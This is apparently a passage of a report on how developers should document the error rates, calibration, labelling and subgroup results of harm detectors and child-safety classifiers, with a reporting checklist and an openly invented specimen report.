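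Model cards have a similar weakness. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% included evaluation metrics, but few described safety tests, bias or limitations in depth. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined nearly 98,000 models on the same site and recorded limitations for only 16.7% and a safety risk assessment for only 9.8%. It also recorded no performance metrics for any model, which is hard to reconcile with the 90% in the first study, so its figures probably depend partly on what its software could extract from the cards.

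The evidence favours a short list made up mostly of numbers, and a journal, customer or regulator that turns down reports with gaps.

### The case for child-safety model cards

Camille François, Margaret Mitchell and three co-authors argued for these cards in an April 2026 article for Tech Policy Press, before OpenAI published the first one for an abuse-image classifier. Mitchell co-created model cards and François is the founding president of ROOST, so both are advocates as well as experts.

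Their main argument is that a safety engineer choosing a classifier usually can't find out whether the developer trained it on real abuse images, or how often it misses AI-generated ones. Teams then set the wrong threshold or assign reviewers to the wrong cases. According to François and her co-authors, organisations routinely give up on tools they can't evaluate, though they base this on experience and give no figures. A team that knows a classifier is weak on some kind of image can send more of those images to human reviewers.

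They also explain why the market hasn't solved the problem. Good documentation helps developers of general AI models compete for users. But fewer than five companies sell classifiers for new abuse images, and their customers find it hard to switch, so a vendor gains little by publishing its error rates. No vendor wants to be the first to publish imperfect figures when there are no others to compare them with.

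The article calls for cards for other child-safety tools too. A detector of grooming, in which an adult builds a child's trust in order to abuse them, might have been trained on real or invented conversations, and might work in only some languages. A self-harm detector has to distinguish a teenager asking for help from someone encouraging others to hurt themselves.

Because possessing abuse images is illegal, François and her co-authors propose closed test servers. A trusted body such as NCMEC or the IWF would keep a set of verified images. Developers would submit their classifiers, the server would run them on the images, and each developer would receive results by type of image and by group without seeing the images. Researchers already use similar secure systems for medical records.

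This is probably the best available way to compare abuse-image classifiers, but the operator would have to design the test carefully:

- The server needs harmless images as well, including difficult ones such as family photographs from the beach. With abuse images alone, it could measure misses but no false alarms.
- A developer who submits 20 versions and publishes the best result will overstate its recall, so the operator should limit submissions or publish their number.
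- NCMEC helped to train OpenAI's classifier. If it also ran a server, it would have to keep the test cases separate from any that it had made available for training.

Like any test on known cases, the server couldn't measure the miss rate on undiscovered material.

### A reporting list

The list below draws on the four templates and on the problems described in earlier sections. "New" means none of the templates requires the item, although individual papers have suggested some of the new items.

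| What to report | Mistake it prevents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, threshold, and how the developer chose it | Applying error rates measured at one threshold to another | Model cards, TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI |
| Counts of all four outcomes | Treating two detectors as equal because they have the same F1 | STARD-AI |
| Miss rate and false-alarm rate, with intervals | Choosing a detector because of a difference that is due to chance | Model cards, STARD-AI |
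| Precision at several stated prevalences | Expecting the precision of a balanced test in real traffic | New |
| Calibration, separately for flagged and unflagged items | Reading a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of harm | TRIPOD+AI; the split is new |
| Who labelled the items, under what policy, and how often they agreed | Blaming the detector for the annotators' mistakes | Datasheets, model cards, TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI |
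| Where the test items came from, and their overlap with training data | Mistaking memory for skill | Datasheets, TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI; checking for rewordings and translations is new |
| Results by group and language, with counts | Relying on an average that hides a group the detector fails | Model cards, TRIPOD+AI; languages are new |
| Date, model version, and what will trigger a new test | Relying on results for a model or traffic that has since changed | Model cards; the triggers are new |

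The developer can use Bayes' rule to calculate precision at stated prevalences from the two error rates, without further testing. These should be prevalences that customers are likely to meet, such as 10%, 1% and 0.1%. STARD-AI has a similar item, which asks whether the test data match real use, but a reader who learns that they don't must still work out how the difference affects precision.

A report should give calibration separately for the items the detector flags and the items it doesn't, rather than splitting them by true label as Hu did. Moderators can then make a useful comparison between the average score of the flagged items and the share of them that are harmful.

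For the last item, *X-LocVul* (2026), a paper on detecting security flaws in computer code, offers a good example. It recommends storing each threshold together with the prevalence it was meant for, the number of false alarms the team expects, and the date and conditions of the test. In its experiments, a threshold chosen in one period could become unusable later even though the scores still ranked items better than chance. Sahoo and colleagues go further and want developers to retrain safety classifiers after every update to the underlying model. Retesting first seems more sensible, because it takes less work and may show that the error rates haven't changed.

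### A completed specimen

The sample report describes the detector from the 10,000-message example. It uses the same four counts, and the other details are made up to show how specific each entry should be.

| Item | Entry (all values invented) |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Sends chat messages to human moderators. Not for automatic bans or images |
| Threshold | 0.30, chosen on 5,000 separate messages |
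| Outcomes | 90 true positives, 10 false negatives, 198 false positives, 9,702 true negatives |
| Miss rate | 10% (95% interval 6%–17%) |
| False-alarm rate | 2.0% (1.7%–2.3%) |
| Precision | 83% at 10% prevalence, 31% at 1%, 4.3% at 0.1% |
| Calibration, flagged | Average score 0.46; 31% harmful |
| Calibration, unflagged | Average score 0.004; 0.1% harmful |
| Labels | Two trained annotators followed version 2 of the written policy. They disagreed on 58 messages (kappa 0.71), and a senior moderator decided those |
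| Disputed items | 29 of the 100 harmful messages, including 7 of the 10 misses |
| Test data | Random sample of one service's messages from 2–8 March 2026, after training ended. No user appears in both the training and test data |
| English | Missed 5 of 80 harmful messages (6%, interval 3%–14%); flagged 118 of 7,920 benign ones (1.5%) |
| Spanish | Missed 5 of 20 harmful messages (25%, interval 11%–47%); flagged 80 of 1,980 benign ones (4.0%) |
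| Version and next test | Version 1.3. Retest by September 2026, after any change to the model or policy, or if the share of messages flagged (2.9%) moves outside 2%–4% |

The overall miss rate of 10% is a poor guide for a Spanish-language service. The detector may miss between one in nine and almost half of harmful Spanish messages, and it wrongly flags harmless Spanish messages nearly three times as often as harmless English ones. To estimate the Spanish miss rate more precisely, the developer would need many more harmful messages in Spanish.

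The label entries show that most of the detector's misses were messages that people also found hard to judge. It missed 3 of the 71 messages that both annotators considered harmful (4%) and 7 of the 29 on which they had disagreed (24%).

The calibration entry shows moderators that the scores for flagged messages are too high to read as probabilities. Moderators who read them that way would expect about 132 of the 288 flagged messages to be harmful, but only 90 were.

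The last entry is the share of messages the detector flags, which an operator can track without labels. A sudden change is a reason to investigate. A steady share is only weak evidence that the detector still works well, because misses and false alarms can increase together and leave the share unchanged.

### Objections to fuller reports

Publishing a detector's weaknesses could help people evade it. François and her co-authors reply that security specialists stopped relying on secrecy alone long ago, because attackers find weaknesses for themselves, and now use several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't defeat the whole system. This is a good answer for overall error rates, because knowing that a detector misses 10% of harmful messages doesn't tell anyone which messages will get through.

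The reply is weaker for specific gaps, such as a way of editing an image that makes a classifier miss it. Developers could share those privately with the operators who need to plan around them. OpenAI already has a way to do this for its abuse-image classifier, which ROOST says is available only to organisations that apply and are approved. Secrecy protects very little for guard models that anyone can download, because attackers can test as many prompts as they like.

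Legal limits on test data are a serious obstacle for abuse images but for few other kinds of harm. Closed servers would help. Until they exist, a developer can still publish the number of images in its test, where they came from and the error rates, without sharing any of the images.

The work involved is a more serious objection for small developers. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluation Cards* that checklists people fill in by hand duplicate work and have never become popular. Their alternative collects existing results automatically, and they consider a partly completed card useful. The median benchmark of the 635 they checked had documentation for only 10.7% of the items they looked for.

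Language models can write some of the report. *MetaGAI* (2026) tested models that draft cards from research papers and other sources. One model from the Qwen3 family invented almost nothing but left out 21% of the fields it should have filled in. A developer could check a draft like this quickly but would still need to run any missing tests, since a language model can't supply their results.

Labelling takes more work. At 30 seconds a message, the specimen's 10,000 messages would take each annotator about 83 hours. A developer who can't do that much labelling could use 500 harmful and 500 benign messages from existing collections, which would take each annotator about eight hours, and calculate precision at realistic prevalences with Bayes' rule. The false-alarm rate would be less certain, with an interval of about 1.1% to 3.6% around a measured 2%, and the messages might not resemble a customer's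 traffic. The card should mention both limits. A card may also bring a developer more downloads. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model.

A longer list also gives developers more ways to look thorough. A developer can write "may contain bias" under limitations and count the section as complete. Mitchell and colleagues admitted from the start that a model card is only as reliable as the person who writes it, and that standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards.

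Careless fabrication is easier to spot in counts than in prose, because counts have to agree with each other. For example, a recall of 93.5% on 100 harmful messages is impossible. But consistent numbers can come from an easy test, and only an independent test can show that. Independent results are rare in AI. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

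Finally, many readers want a single score, sometimes for good reasons, as the discussion of F1 showed. A full report still lets them rank detectors by one score, and they can choose one that suits how common harm is in their setting and how serious they consider each type of error.

### What to keep in a short report

In medicine, the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline has a separate list of 13 items to report in an abstract. They include the source of the data, the numbers of participants and outcome events, and performance with confidence intervals.

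A report on a harm detector should give the four counts first, because readers can use them to calculate both error rates, their confidence intervals and the precision at any prevalence. The counts mean little without the threshold, the model version, the date, and the source of the test items and labels. The short report should also include the result for the group or language with the highest miss rate. It can leave out calibration if the detector only gives verdicts, but not if customers see the scores or set their own thresholds.

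A full report on the invented detector fits in three sentences: "At a threshold of 0.30, version 1.3 caught 90 of 100 harmful messages and wrongly flagged 198 of 9,900 harmless ones. The messages were a random sample from one chat service in March 2026, labelled by two trained annotators. The detector missed 5 of 20 harmful messages in Spanish."
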